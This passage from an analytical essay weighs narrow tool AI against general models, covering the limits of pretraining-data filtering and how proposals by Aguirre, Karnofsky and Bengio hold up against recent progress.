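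Filtering pretraining data has several limits. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information when it was placed in their input, so an agent with a search engine might look up what its developers had removed. Filtering also protects less when the missing material is easy to get and the model is easy to retrain. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, but other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with further training. Finally, only a developer that trains a model from the start can filter its pretraining data, so companies like Harvey can't use this method.

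Filtering also produces a model that can do almost everything except one thing, which is nearly the opposite of a narrow system. To make a capable language model that knew only medicine, a developer would have to remove most of the general text, but even Bloomberg needed that text. Current methods may not be able to produce a language model that is both narrow and as good as the best general models at professional work.

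### What survives

The record most weakens the hope that the market will choose narrow AI without help. General models, with or without a specialised layer, have won out over narrow AI in most professional work with text. The announcement of *A Better Path* describes Tool AI as economically competitive. That is plausible for protein structures and breast screening, and for general models that people supervise closely. It is unlikely for a narrow legal or medical chatbot unless the law restricts the alternatives. Marcus's advice remains good for the many problems that have a measurable target and plenty of data.

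Aguirre's central proposal, to forbid the combination of all three properties, largely holds up, because the most successful systems in the record are ones he would allow. Progress in general models has weakened his claim that society could manage the remaining tools. He made that claim on the condition that the tools stayed comparable to the best systems of March 2025, when general models could barely write an olympiad proof. By the autumn of 2026, they were helping to solve long-standing open problems. Governments would now have to hold AI below the level of what companies already sell, or show that they can manage much stronger systems.

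Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default was wrong, but his safety argument did not depend on it. A general model that only gives advice may well be safer than one that acts, and contests between specialised and general models cannot test that. The same goes for Bengio's Scientist AI. The hardest question for that proposal is whether a system can become extremely good at explaining the world without choosing its own experiments, which Branwen thinks gives agents much of their advantage. A useful early test would be to build a Scientist AI and an agent with the same computing budget and compare how well they predict the results of experiments neither has seen.
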